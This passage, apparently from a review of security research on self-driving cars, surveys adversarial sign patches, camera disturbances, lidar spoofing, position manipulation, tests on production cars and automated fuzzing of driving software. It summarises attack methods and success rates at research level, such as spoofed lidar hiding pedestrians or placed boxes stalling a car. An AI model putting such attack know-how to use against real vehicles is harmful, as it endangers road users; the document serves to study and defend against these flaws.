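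Wong and colleagues calculate that TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30 percent of locations in the simulated town. But the rule corrects only the car's direction, so it does not protect against an unwanted stop. It also relies on correct position data, which the attacker in this study could not change. The test was not adaptive, because the attacker did not know about the rule. An attacker who did might look for places where a dangerous path still falls within the rule's limits.

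### End-to-end agents with disturbed cameras

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects on two end-to-end agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, which combine camera and lidar data. They altered only the camera images, not the street or the other sensors' data, to imitate electromagnetic interference, blur from sound waves, and digitally added false objects.

They measured performance with the competition's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a fixed number, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 42. These are some of the results when the disturbance affected every image:

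| Agent | Disturbance | Route completed | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | None | 100% | 1.0 | 100 |
| Transfuser | Blur | 64.8% | 0.0019 | 0.13 |
| Transfuser | Strong interference | 0.26% | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| Interfuser | None | 74.2% | 1.0 | 74.2 |
| Interfuser | Blur | 9.2% | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| Interfuser | Medium interference | 100% | 1.0 | 100 |

The driving score fell by up to 99 percent, but it does not distinguish between different kinds of failure. Under blur, Transfuser covered almost two thirds of the route while committing many infractions. Under strong interference, it drove about 3 metres of a 1,130-metre route and did not hit anything. Both scores are close to zero, although only the first car endangered others. A safety engineer would want to see route completion and infractions separately.

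Interfuser did better in several disturbed runs than in its undisturbed one. Its safety controller makes it cautious, and without any attack it stopped so often that it ran out of time. Small changes in timing may have altered its encounters with other traffic, and results may vary widely from run to run. This is more plausible than interference improving its driving. Each published score also appears to come from a single run, because many are exact products of the penalty numbers. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to dismiss, but the smaller differences between settings may be due to chance.

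Blurring only about two images a second also lowered Transfuser's score from 100 to 36, though it still finished the route. Sahu and colleagues propose a detector that compares overlapping camera views and successive images. It identified all three disturbances without an error on a separate route, but they had trained it on the same three disturbances and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

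### A wrong position and a late message

A car can also drive dangerously because its estimate of its own position is wrong, even if it detects every object correctly. Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper, using the open-source driving system Autoware. Autoware works out where the car is by comparing lidar scans with a stored map. They manipulated the simulated lidar data in four settings, from a dense city centre to a rural road.

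The position error reached 23 metres. Combining the lidar estimate with motion-sensor and speed data reduced it, but errors of more than 7 metres remained, mostly along the direction of travel. Cars left their lane, missed traffic signals and drove onto the pavement. Autoware's check, which rejects a position if the scan matches the map too poorly, was active at its default setting. The error could persist after the manipulation ended, because each new estimate starts from the previous one.

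These results show that two of the safeguards described above depend on the car knowing its position. A stop line stored in the map can protect a car from an altered sign, but if the car is 7 metres further forward than its software calculates, it will stop 7 metres too late. A rule that steers towards the next point on the route could steer the car off the road if its calculated position is wrong. Attacks on signs and on position need different skills, but a test of either safeguard should include a case in which the calculated position is false.

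Cars may also receive information by radio from other vehicles or roadside equipment (V2X communication). In *A Security Evaluation Framework for V2X Communication in Autonomous Driving System*, Hirai, Tanaka and colleagues connected such messages to Autoware in the AWSIM simulator. They tested messages that assist the car at intersections and warn it of sudden obstacles, and measured the effects of delayed and lost messages. The messages helped the car detect hazards earlier, but attacks could significantly degrade its performance. The failures of the whole car did not always match the measurements of individual components. Messages also arrive late without an attacker, so a safety team could use the same test.

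### Few studies get this far

The best-known simulated test of combined sensors is *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, which Cao and colleagues published in 2021. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, Cao's team shaped a traffic cone so that neither the camera nor the lidar detected it, and the car hit it. This was an early counterexample to the idea that a second type of sensor is enough protection.

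That study is among the 21 papers in the taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues. They filtered 9,748 search results by venue to 1,125, then by title and abstract to 30. Following citations raised the number to 50, and reading the papers in full cut it to 21. Eighteen are about cars and three about drones. Most used only simulation for testing. One covers attacks on prediction and planning, and none covers attacks on localization, although the search ended in January 2024, before the Autoware study appeared.

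The reviewers excluded papers that reported an attack on a vehicle but no failure of the whole system. This suits a taxonomy of how attacks cause failures, but the 21 papers therefore cannot show how often attacks fail. Read alone, they would make attacks seem much more effective than the stop-sign tests would.

### How far to trust the simulator

Shen and colleagues checked PASS against real footage. They drove towards an altered stop sign 20 times at 10 mph, recorded the detector's confidence, and compared each drive with a single simulated one. The average correlation was 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect linear match, and they considered this sufficient for security tests.

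The correlation of 0.75 between simulated and real detection confidence is encouraging but fairly limited evidence that the simulation matches real drives. It means that the simulated values account for about 56 percent of the variation in the real ones (0.75²). Part of the match may come from the sign getting larger as the car approaches, which happens in both cases. A correlation can also be high even if the simulated confidence is always too low, which matters because the detector reports a sign only when its confidence is above a fixed threshold. A better check would compare whether the real and simulated cars stop.

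In the tests by Wong and colleagues, the simulator's daylight washed out the colours of the printed patterns, so the researchers switched off lighting effects on them. This probably helped the attacker, since a real pattern would be in sun and shadow. The successful stopping attacks may therefore be harder to reproduce on a real street, while the failure of the steering attacks is more convincing because it occurred under conditions that favoured the attacker.

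Researchers also need each other's code to make fair comparisons, because an attack may fail in simulation if it was reproduced inaccurately. Shen and colleagues found that only seven of 34 papers from security conferences had released their code, compared with more than half of those from computer-vision and machine-learning conferences. Among papers on sensor attacks, only one in 12 had done so, partly because these attacks involve custom hardware. Wang and colleagues asked the inventors of the stop-sign attacks for code, but none could provide it, so they rebuilt two attacks and used sign images from the inventors of a third. One rebuilt attack had a success rate of 61.0 percent, close to the original 63.5 percent. The third attack hid the sign from one detector in only 5.2 percent of images overall, perhaps because Wang and colleagues had a different version of that detector.

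Publishing code lowers the skill an attacker needs. Publishing the driving software and the test scenarios is less risky, and it lets outsiders test the software. Nine of the agents submitted to the CARLA Leaderboard have open code, so a group that had no part in building them could test three of them.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure different outcomes. An attack must hide a stop sign throughout a particular stretch of road to make a car run it. It can lower a driving score by causing an infraction anywhere on a route of more than a kilometre, or by making the car stop. Lowering the score is much easier, so a large fall in the driving score does not contradict a stop-sign violation rate of zero.

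They also differ in what the attacker can do. An altered sign occupies a small part of the image for a few seconds, whereas Sahu and colleagues disturbed whole images from every camera for the entire drive. Sound waves can blur a camera's images, but a simulator that edits the images cannot show whether anyone could maintain that blur on a moving car for a kilometre.

Driving software also differs in how long it remembers an object. A modular system with a tracker can keep a sign in memory for two seconds, but trackers vary widely. Wang and colleagues also tested settings from Apollo, Baidu's open driving system, which drop an object after six missed images, and from Autoware, which drop it after five. If a detector has a 90 percent chance of missing each image independently, the chance of six misses in a row is 53 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for 40 in a row. An end-to-end agent may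 have no separate tracker, and its designers cannot easily tell how long an earlier image affects its driving.

Even two studies on the same platform can be hard to compare. Wong and colleagues and Sahu and colleagues both used CARLA and agents from the same competition, but chose different agents, simulated towns and disturbances, so it is unclear whether Interfuser would have ignored the patterns that stopped TCP. Wong and colleagues propose a public leaderboard for attacks and defences, on which every agent would face the same tests. The leaderboard would need to report collisions, rule violations and unwanted stops separately, and to include ordinary faults such as a frozen camera, so that safety and security engineers could compare their results on the same roads.

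## Tests on physical and production vehicles

Sign attacks that work on detectors in the laboratory have mostly failed on production cars. In the largest published test, 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack had no effect, and the other two, both on the same car, worked every time. Researchers have had more success making cars display false signs and disturbing a lidar from the roadside. But their samples are small, and the self-driving vehicle in the lidar tests never went faster than 15 km/h.

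### One car at a time

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla Model S, a human-driven car with driver assistance. The researchers put stickers on the road that Autopilot detected as lane markings, and the car steered into the oncoming lane. They also broke into the car's software and steered the car with a wireless gamepad, even when Autopilot was off. In a third test, they set off the automatic wipers by showing images of water to the camera.

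The researchers found the flaws in 2017 and 2018 and reported them to Tesla, according to The Register (2019). Tesla fixed the steering flaw with a software update but called the lane test unrealistic, MIT Technology Review reported. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* adds that Tesla expected the driver to take over if the car failed to recognise lanes, and did not consider the report eligible for its bug bounty, a reward for finding flaws. Tesla also dismissed the wiper test, saying in a statement to Electrek that the researchers had put a television directly in front of the windscreen.

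Tesla's reply about the driver was reasonable for a Level 2 car but would not apply at Level 4. Tesla also reacted differently to attacks on the car's electronics than to changes in its surroundings, and the standards make the same distinction.

Keen Lab first concluded that Autopilot's lane recognition "has good robustness", according to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*. The system handled broken or partly covered markings well, but this tolerance apparently made it more likely to accept false ones. Later tests with road signs found a similar difference between hiding something from a car and making it detect something false.

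In February 2020, the security company McAfee reported that a small change to a 35 mph sign made the Mobileye camera in older Teslas read it as 85 mph. With adaptive cruise control on, the car began to accelerate. A newer Mobileye camera did not misread the sign in McAfee's tests. Mobileye replied that the altered sign could mislead a person too, and neither Mobileye nor Tesla announced plans to change the older cars.

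Projected images can also mislead a car. The 2021 survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a test in which a vehicle interpreted projected traffic signs as real. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues found that a Tesla and a separate Mobileye driver-assistance unit could react to images shown for less than half a second. Tesla again replied that Autopilot needs an attentive driver.

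These demonstrations proved that particular products could fail, but they are no guide to how many other cars would fail in the same way.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested production cars in the same way. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024 that recognise signs and display them to the driver. Each model came from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Two models recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which gave five pairs of car and sign.

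Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that hide signs and had already worked on detectors they weren't designed for. These were the 2018 sticker attack on detectors, an attack by Zhao and colleagues from 2019, and one by Jia and colleagues from 2022. Because the cars' software is secret, Wang and colleagues developed each attack on two public detectors and hoped it would also work on the cars. With five pairs of car and sign, this made 30 combinations.

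The testers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of an empty car park, in similar sunlight. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. An attack counted as successful if the display did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
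| 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, but neither hid the speed limit sign from it. The attack with the highest published transfer rate never worked, although its inventors had reported success against one unidentified production car. Results on research models therefore predicted poorly which attacks would work on these cars.

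The drop from 51.6 to 6.67 percent occurred partly because Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past a sign, whereas earlier work generally measured success image by image.

Errors in rebuilding the attacks are a less likely explanation. None of the inventors had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks and tested them under the original conditions. Their versions scored 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 percent, compared with 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 percent in the original papers.

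The tests measured only what appeared on the display. Even the two successes do not show that a car would run a stop sign, since a person was driving.

### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs in memory. To check, they parked each car, displayed a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars retained the sign every time, and the fourth never did. In this feature, which the researchers call spatial memorization, the car stores a sign's type and position and clears them only after passing that position, however long that takes. An ordinary object tracker usually discards an object within three seconds.

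Remembering detected signs is useful in normal driving, because a lorry may block the camera's view of a sign for several seconds. It also makes hiding a sign harder and showing the car a false sign easier, since a single detection puts the sign in memory.

Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign with a probability of 90 percent each time will hide it all ten times with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. An attack that produces a false sign with a probability of only 10 percent each time will work at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The hiding attack is nine times as likely to work on a single detection, but over the whole approach it succeeds only about half as often.

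Wang and colleagues developed two measures from this idea. Let d be the distance from which a detector can find the sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest time the car needs to memorise a sign. The car then has m = d/(vt) chances to memorise it. The researchers divide the distance into n equal stretches and measure the attack's success rate in each, from p₁ to pₙ. The chance of success over the whole approach is then:

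- for hiding a sign, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(m/n)
- for showing a false sign, 1 − [(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)]^(m/n)

The 2018 attack had an average success rate of 56.8 percent against the detector it was designed for, measured over six stretches of 5 metres. Starting nearest the sign, the rates were 41.8, 10.0, 23.8, 65.4, 99.9 and 100 percent. At 30 mph, a car that needs half a second to memorise a sign has about 4.5 chances to do so in 30 metres. The six rates multiply to 0.0065, and raising that to the power of 4.5/6 gives about a 2 percent chance that the attack succeeds throughout the approach. The attack almost always works at a distance, but the car will probably detect the sign as it gets closer.

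Wang and colleagues averaged such results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and memorisation times of up to one second. These are their figures for stop signs, with each attack used against the detector it was designed for:

| Attack | Average success per image | Success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

On six other detectors, the three attacks had average success rates of 39.1 percent per image and 12.6 percent over the whole approach. Another attack from the 2019 paper, which creates false stop signs, succeeded in 64.2 percent of approaches on the same six detectors, compared with 12.4 percent for that paper's hiding attack.

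The choice of measure can also change how useful an improvement looks. One refinement to a false-sign attack raised its success rate per image by 22 percentage points, but raised its success rate over the vehicle's whole approach to the sign only from 98.2 to 100 percent.

The formulas treat the chances as independent, but real misses tend to cluster. In the example with ten chances, if every chance had the same outcome, the hiding attack would succeed 90 percent of the time and the false sign 10 percent. Real results should lie between these figures and those the formulas give, so the formulas probably overstate how much memory hinders hiding attacks and helps false signs.

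### What memory does not explain

Spatial memorization cannot explain all the failed attacks on production cars. The car without this feature resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the only car that any attack fooled had it. The attacks may not have transferred to some of the cars' detectors. Wang and colleagues say only that memorization might be a major factor, and their evidence does not support a stronger claim.

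The low speed may also have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign at 5 mph, and just over three at 35 mph. If memorising a sign takes one second, the car has 22 chances to do so at the lower speed and three at the higher. An attack with an independent 80 percent chance of success each time would hide the sign throughout the approach less than 1 percent of the time at 5 mph and about 51 percent of the time at 35 mph. In the same group's 2023 simulations, redesigned hiding attacks also worked better at higher speeds.

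A later test supports the prediction that false signs are easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) drove two production cars past images designed to look like signs to the software but not to people. They made ten runs in each set-up, clearing the cars' memory between runs, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. In 97 percent of the runs, the cars displayed a false 5 km/h speed limit or a false warning about children crossing.

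This result is much higher than the 6.67 percent for hidden signs, but the attack was newer, so memory may explain only part of the difference. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that two cars and two types of sign may not be representative. Two of the researchers also worked on the earlier study, so an independent test would be valuable. As before, they measured the display, not the car's driving.

### Lidar at driving speed

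Before 2025, tests of false lidar signals against moving vehicles had reached at most 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested such signals at up to 60 km/h and from up to 110 metres away. In the 60 km/h tests, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof. A pedestrian stood beside the lane on a private road, and the researchers checked whether detection software could find the pedestrian in the lidar data. They made four runs at each speed. The second lidar in the table has a feature that helps it recognise its own laser pulses.

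| Distance to pedestrian | First lidar: detected without attack | First lidar: attack success at 60 km/h | Second lidar: detected without attack | Second lidar: attack success at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

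The attack on the first lidar hid the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was 20 metres away, which Sato and colleagues give as the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. The attack was not noticeably less effective at higher speeds.

For the second lidar, the attack's effect is clear only at longer distances. Between 20 and 30 metres, the software found the pedestrian only 49 percent of the time without any attack, so a 50 percent success rate at that range may be due entirely to ordinary misses.

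In a separate test, the researchers used a vehicle driven by Autoware.ai, an earlier version of the open-source Autoware system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres from an inflatable car. With the attack, it failed to detect the car and hit it at 5 km/h. In another drive, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there throughout the attack. Sato and colleagues give no success rate for these drives, but the drives show that false lidar data can change how a real vehicle behaves.

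Sato and colleagues never tested a vehicle that was both driving itself and moving at 60 km/h, because their track was not suitable. They argue that causing a crash at that speed is very likely feasible. This is plausible for a vehicle that detects objects with lidar alone, as theirs did, but a robotaxi also has cameras and radar. They accept that combining different sensors could reduce the risk and that companies such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures. They also assumed a straight, flat road.

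The false wall required an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern, and newer models that vary their timing can block that attack. The attack that hides objects leaves a distinctive random pattern in the data, which Sato and colleagues think software could recognise fairly easily. They suggest that the car should at least slow down when it detects this pattern. Slowing down would also help if the lidar was broken, so safety and security teams could share the same check.

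### Vehicles that outsiders can inspect

Tsuruoka, Nomoto and colleagues argue in *A Practical Guide to Building a White-Box End-to-End Autonomous Driving Testbed* that closed software makes results from production cars hard to explain and reproduce. They connected Autoware to a vehicle with electronic controls, which lets researchers trace an error from the camera image to the brakes. They documented the problems they met and showed the result at the VehicleSec conference in 2025. Their videos include tests of emergency stopping and attacks on pedestrian detection.

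Earlier work by members of the same group showed why this is necessary. Nomoto, Fukunaga and colleagues (2024) built a platform for testing the whole driving system and found that attacks that fooled the object detector 80 percent of the time or less did not change how the vehicle behaved. That threshold probably depends on the software and its settings, so it is not a reliable pass mark for other developers.

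Small robots are a cheaper option. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, used two platforms that follow a track with a single camera at 1 to 2 metres per second. Each trial lasted 13 seconds, with five seconds of normal driving and then eight seconds under attack, and they ran ten trials per attack. All their main figures come from the more powerful of the two platforms:

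| Disturbance | Average steering deviation | Extra processing time | Loss of frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| Changed steering commands | 0.723 | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial changes to camera images | 0.419 | 3,360% | 68.5% |
| Dropped camera images | 0.083 | 25.3% | 74.8% |
| False lane lines projected on the track | 0.274 | −6.5% | 4.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues propose using these patterns to identify which kind of attack is under way. For example, large steering errors at a normal frame rate would suggest false lane lines or changed commands.

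However, part of the pattern comes from the test setup. The researchers assumed that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle, and they calculated the adversarial images on the vehicle's own computer, which is why processing took so much longer. A printed pattern beside the track would not slow the computer in that way. Some of the statistics are also doubtful. In a test that delayed the images, processing time rose by 1,317 percent on average. The paper marks this increase as highly significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1,104 to 3,738 percent, which includes zero.

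The results on dropped images are also useful to safety engineers, because an overloaded computer can lose images without an attack. The losses triggered the robot's emergency protocols in about 2 percent of trials.

Other platforms combine real and simulated vehicles. In *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), small physical robots share an environment with simulated ones, so researchers can test traffic situations that would otherwise need many real vehicles. *MetAdv* (2025) connects a simulator to a physical vehicle for adversarial tests. These set-ups are safer than a crowded track, but simulated traffic reaches the vehicle as data rather than as light on its sensors.

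### Three runs of one software version

Track tests are slow, which keeps samples small. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car for three runs past each of 14 signs, because they had to circle back and change the signs by hand. They estimated that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the sunlight would change and affect the results. Safety researchers face similar limits. Because resources were limited, the track tests of a Tesla Model 3 and a Lincoln MKZ in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) served only to check that the test method worked on real vehicles.

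Three runs leave a lot of room for chance. At the 95 percent confidence level, three failures rule out only success rates above 63 percent (0.37³ is about 0.05), and three successes rule out only rates below 37 percent. Wang and colleagues say they could not calculate statistical significance for individual combinations because the results never varied, but these limits can be calculated without variation. Their better argument is that each drive gave the car many chances to detect the sign, and the outcome was the same every time.

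They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high because it counts all sales by five brands, although the researchers tested only four, and assumes that every model from a brand behaves like the one they drove. The two successful attacks cast doubt on that assumption, since they did not transfer from one type of sign to another even on the same car.

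A software update can also make a result out of date. Keen Lab stated which version of Tesla's software it had broken into, so readers could tell whether a car was still running it. Manufacturers may since have changed the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, making them either easier or harder to fool. A manufacturer could keep a small set of altered and unaltered signs and repeat the same drives after every update, just as software teams already rerun ordinary tests.

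### Track safety and disclosure

Tests that might make a car crash must be run where a crash would hurt nobody. Wang and colleagues used a car park roof with no other people or vehicles, and made sure that nobody could see their altered signs from a public road. Sato and colleagues used a private road, kept other people off it, and gave protective goggles to anyone the laser might reach. Their pedestrian stood 2 metres outside the lane, and the self-driving vehicle hit an inflatable car rather than a real one.

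These necessary precautions also limit what the tests can show. The car park's speed limit was 5 mph, which probably made signs harder to hide, and the researchers kept the self-driving vehicle slow to avoid damaging the test site. Soft targets and a larger closed track would allow faster tests without putting anyone at risk.

Researchers also have to decide what to disclose and to whom. Wang and colleagues reported their results to all four manufacturers and agreed not to identify the cars. They listed five models, including one they had not tested, so that readers could not be sure which four they used. Ma and colleagues also concealed the brands. Before publishing, Sato and colleagues informed companies that use lidar in Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles.

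Leaving the tested model unnamed gives its manufacturer time to repair a flaw before anyone can exploit it, and may make companies more willing to cooperate. But owners cannot find out whether their car is affected, and other researchers cannot check whether an update fixed the problem. Naming the model once a repair is available would be a sensible compromise for software flaws. It would work less well for a lidar with a hardware flaw, since cars may keep the same sensor for years.

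An approval authority could do some of this checking without public disclosure by asking for the researchers' report and repeating the test on the current software.

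## Automated search for dangerous situations

Track tests are slow, so researchers can try only a few situations and have to choose them in advance. In a simulator, they can leave the choice to a program that runs a drive, scores how close it came to a failure, and changes the situation to bring the next drive closer. Safety and security engineers both use this kind of search, and it has uncovered dozens of flaws in open-source driving software. But the number of failures it finds doesn't measure how often a car would fail on the road.

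### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Many of these tests are called adversarial, a word with three meanings in this field. It can describe an input made to fool a model, such as an altered sign or the imperceptible image changes in *UniAda* (2026). It can also mean another road user who behaves awkwardly in a test, such as a driver who cuts in. The third meaning is a search algorithm that looks for the worst case, which may be a pedestrian's path, a sensor error or a patch of ice.

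A hostile input necessarily involves an attacker, but drivers often cut in without meaning harm, and a search algorithm is a tester's tool. Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles*, treat adversarial attacks as a threat and adversarial testing as a way to validate a car. This testing includes cyber attacks, but also sudden obstacles and unexpected weather. A company could therefore truthfully report that its car had passed adversarial tests even if nobody had tried to deceive it.

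### How the search works

Fuzzing is the most common form of automated search. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *DriveFuzz*, built a fuzzer for complete driving systems, which works as follows:

1. Choose a route through a simulated town that the car has already completed safely, in sunny weather and with no traffic.
2. Add a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery patch, and create several variations of the scene.
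3. Run each variation and check whether the car hits something, breaks a traffic rule or stands still for more than 60 seconds without a good reason.
4. If nothing goes wrong, score how badly the car drove.
5. Keep the variation with the worst score, add something else to it, and repeat.

The score is −(n + k/d), where n is the number of moments of hard acceleration, hard braking, hard turning or skidding, d is the smallest distance to another road user, and k is a constant that the tester sets. With k = 1 and distances in metres, a drive with three moments of hard braking and a closest approach of 2 metres scores −3.5. A smooth drive that passes 25 centimetres from a pedestrian scores −4, so the search would continue from the second drive.

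Kim and colleagues also required objects to start a few metres apart and capped pedestrian speed at about 6 mph, so nobody could leap in front of the car at the last moment. Without such limits, a search soon produces many collisions that no driver could avoid.

Starting from 40 routes, DriveFuzz found 34 bugs in a week, 33 of them new. Seventeen of the new bugs were in Autoware, 13 were in a driving program supplied with the CARLA simulator, and three were in the simulator itself. Two involved stop signs. Autoware detected the signs but did not label them in a way the rest of the software could use, so it did not respond. CARLA's program treated them as red lights and waited forever for green. Almost any drive past a stop sign would have revealed either bug, so the total partly reflects how immature the software was.

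*AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), an earlier tool, varied only the manoeuvres of other vehicles. It used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most dangerous scenarios and recombines and alters them to make new ones. It scored scenarios by the car's safety potential, which is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. A car with 40 metres of clear road and a stopping distance of 25 metres has a safety potential, or margin, of 15 metres.

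According to Kim and colleagues, AV-Fuzzer used two other vehicles with fixed starting positions and found five kinds of crash, such as hitting a vehicle that cut in. DriveFuzz reproduced all five. Kim and colleagues concluded from AV-Fuzzer's design and code that it would miss 26 of their 34 bugs, but they did not run the two tools side by side.

The choice of score also determines what a search is likely to miss. Kim and colleagues give the example of a false curved lane painted on a straight road. A car that followed it smoothly onto the pavement would keep a good score until it left the road, so the score would not show that the search was getting closer to a failure. A security team would need a different score, such as how far the car strays from its original route.

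### The most likely failure

No car can avoid every possible failure, so safety engineers also want to know which failures are most likely, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) explains. Adaptive stress testing came from tests of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. The search program controlled the movements of one or two pedestrians and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed.

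The program searched for the drive with the fewest penalty points. Each time step added log(1 + M) points, where M measures how far the chosen movements and sensor errors were from average behaviour. A drive that ended without a collision received another 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The best result was therefore a collision that needed as little unusual behaviour as possible.

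This penalty is only a rough substitute for probability. One movement nine standard deviations from the average adds 2.3 points, while four movements of one standard deviation add a total of 2.8. The program would choose the single extreme movement, although it is vastly less likely under the bell curve that Koren and colleagues assumed.

Koren and colleagues compared two search methods, one that builds a tree of possible action sequences and one that trains a neural network to choose the actions. Both found collisions in all three set-ups. They report that the neural network needed less than 1 percent as many simulation steps as the tree search, but their figures for one set-up are 800,000 steps for the neural network and 1.85 million for the tree search, or 43 percent. They had also multiplied the average for the tree search by 100, to represent the repeated runs they considered necessary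 for a reliable result. The neural network found the more likely collision in all three set-ups.

Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collisions in two of the three set-ups and, in the third, the car, which ignored people until they stepped into the road. They had deliberately used a simple, unsafe driving program, so the result shows that the method works but doesn't show how real cars behave. They suggested searching only for collisions that are the car's fault, which requires a formal definition of fault.

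A search can also keep finding the same failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), the original scoring mostly produced one scenario, in which a pedestrian walked too close to a car that had already stopped. A modified score also produced cases in which the car braked too little or followed another car too closely.

Penalising unlikely behaviour makes sense when searching for accidents. An attacker can do something unlikely on purpose, so a security team should remove that penalty and limit the search to what a person could physically do.

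### Cars that stop for no reason

Most searches look for crashes, but a robotaxi that stops without cause can block a road. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, built PlanFuzz to find such stops in the planning software. A car should stop for a box in its lane, so to separate excessive caution from sensible caution, they wrote rules for situations in which the plan should not change, such as when every added object is outside the lane. PlanFuzz is a white-box method. It varies the objects within those rules and uses the planner's code to measure how close the planner is to changing its decision.

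Wan and colleagues tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware with 11,912 starting situations and found nine vulnerabilities. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could prevent a lane change the car needed to reach its destination, and one could cause emergency braking. In simulation, Autoware stopped on a clear road because of cardboard boxes beside the lane and had not moved half an hour later. Apollo waited indefinitely at an empty junction with stop signs because bicycles were parked nearby. The researchers also drove a real car past a box and a bin and fed the recorded lidar data to Autoware, which output a decision to stop in every frame.

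They then removed parts of PlanFuzz to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Average time to find a vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Complete | 46 seconds |
| Without guidance from the planner's code | 208 seconds |
| Without the rules for placing objects | 165 seconds |
| General-purpose fuzzer | None found in 24 hours |

All versions started from situations in which the complete version had already succeeded. This may have favoured the complete version, but the general-purpose fuzzer's failure is still striking.

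Wan and colleagues attribute eight of the nine vulnerabilities to excessive caution and one to a probable programming error. The error should be easy to fix. Reducing the car's safety margin around objects could prevent some of the other stops but might also bring the car too close to a real obstacle. They suggest a margin that shrinks at low speed, which seems sensible but would need its own safety tests.

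Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the same needless stops can happen by accident. They treat the stops as security problems because a person can easily move boxes and bicycles, choose where to put them and do it repeatedly. A stop outside a fire station could do far more harm than one on a quiet street.

### Faults at the worst moment

Fault injection can use the same kind of search to decide which fault to introduce and when. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. Random single faults, such as one wrong throttle command, caused no hazards, because new sensor data arrived several times a second and other parts of the software smoothed out the error.

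The effect of a fault depended heavily on its timing. In one simulated motorway drive, another car cut in front of the autonomous car and reduced its safety potential from 20 metres to 2. A fault at that moment tripled the throttle command, and the autonomous car crashed. With a safety potential of 20 metres, the same fault might have had no lasting effect.

To find such moments, Jha and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how values in the driving software affect one another. They trained it on simulated drives with and without faults. For each moment of a drive, the network predicted how a fault would change the car's movement, and from this they calculated the new safety potential. They then simulated only the faults predicted to reduce it to zero or below.

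They applied this method to Baidu's Apollo in three drives of 2,400 scenes each. With 41 types of fault per scene, there were 295,200 possible single faults. The network selected 561 of them in less than four hours, and 460 of those, or 82 percent, caused a hazard. The hazards occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 scenes, typically when the car had just detected a pedestrian or started to brake.

Jha and colleagues calculate that the method was 3,690 times faster than testing every fault, which would have taken 615 days. But the 615 days cover only one of the three drives, and the calculation leaves out the 54 hours needed to simulate the selected faults. With both corrections, the method was roughly 760 times faster.

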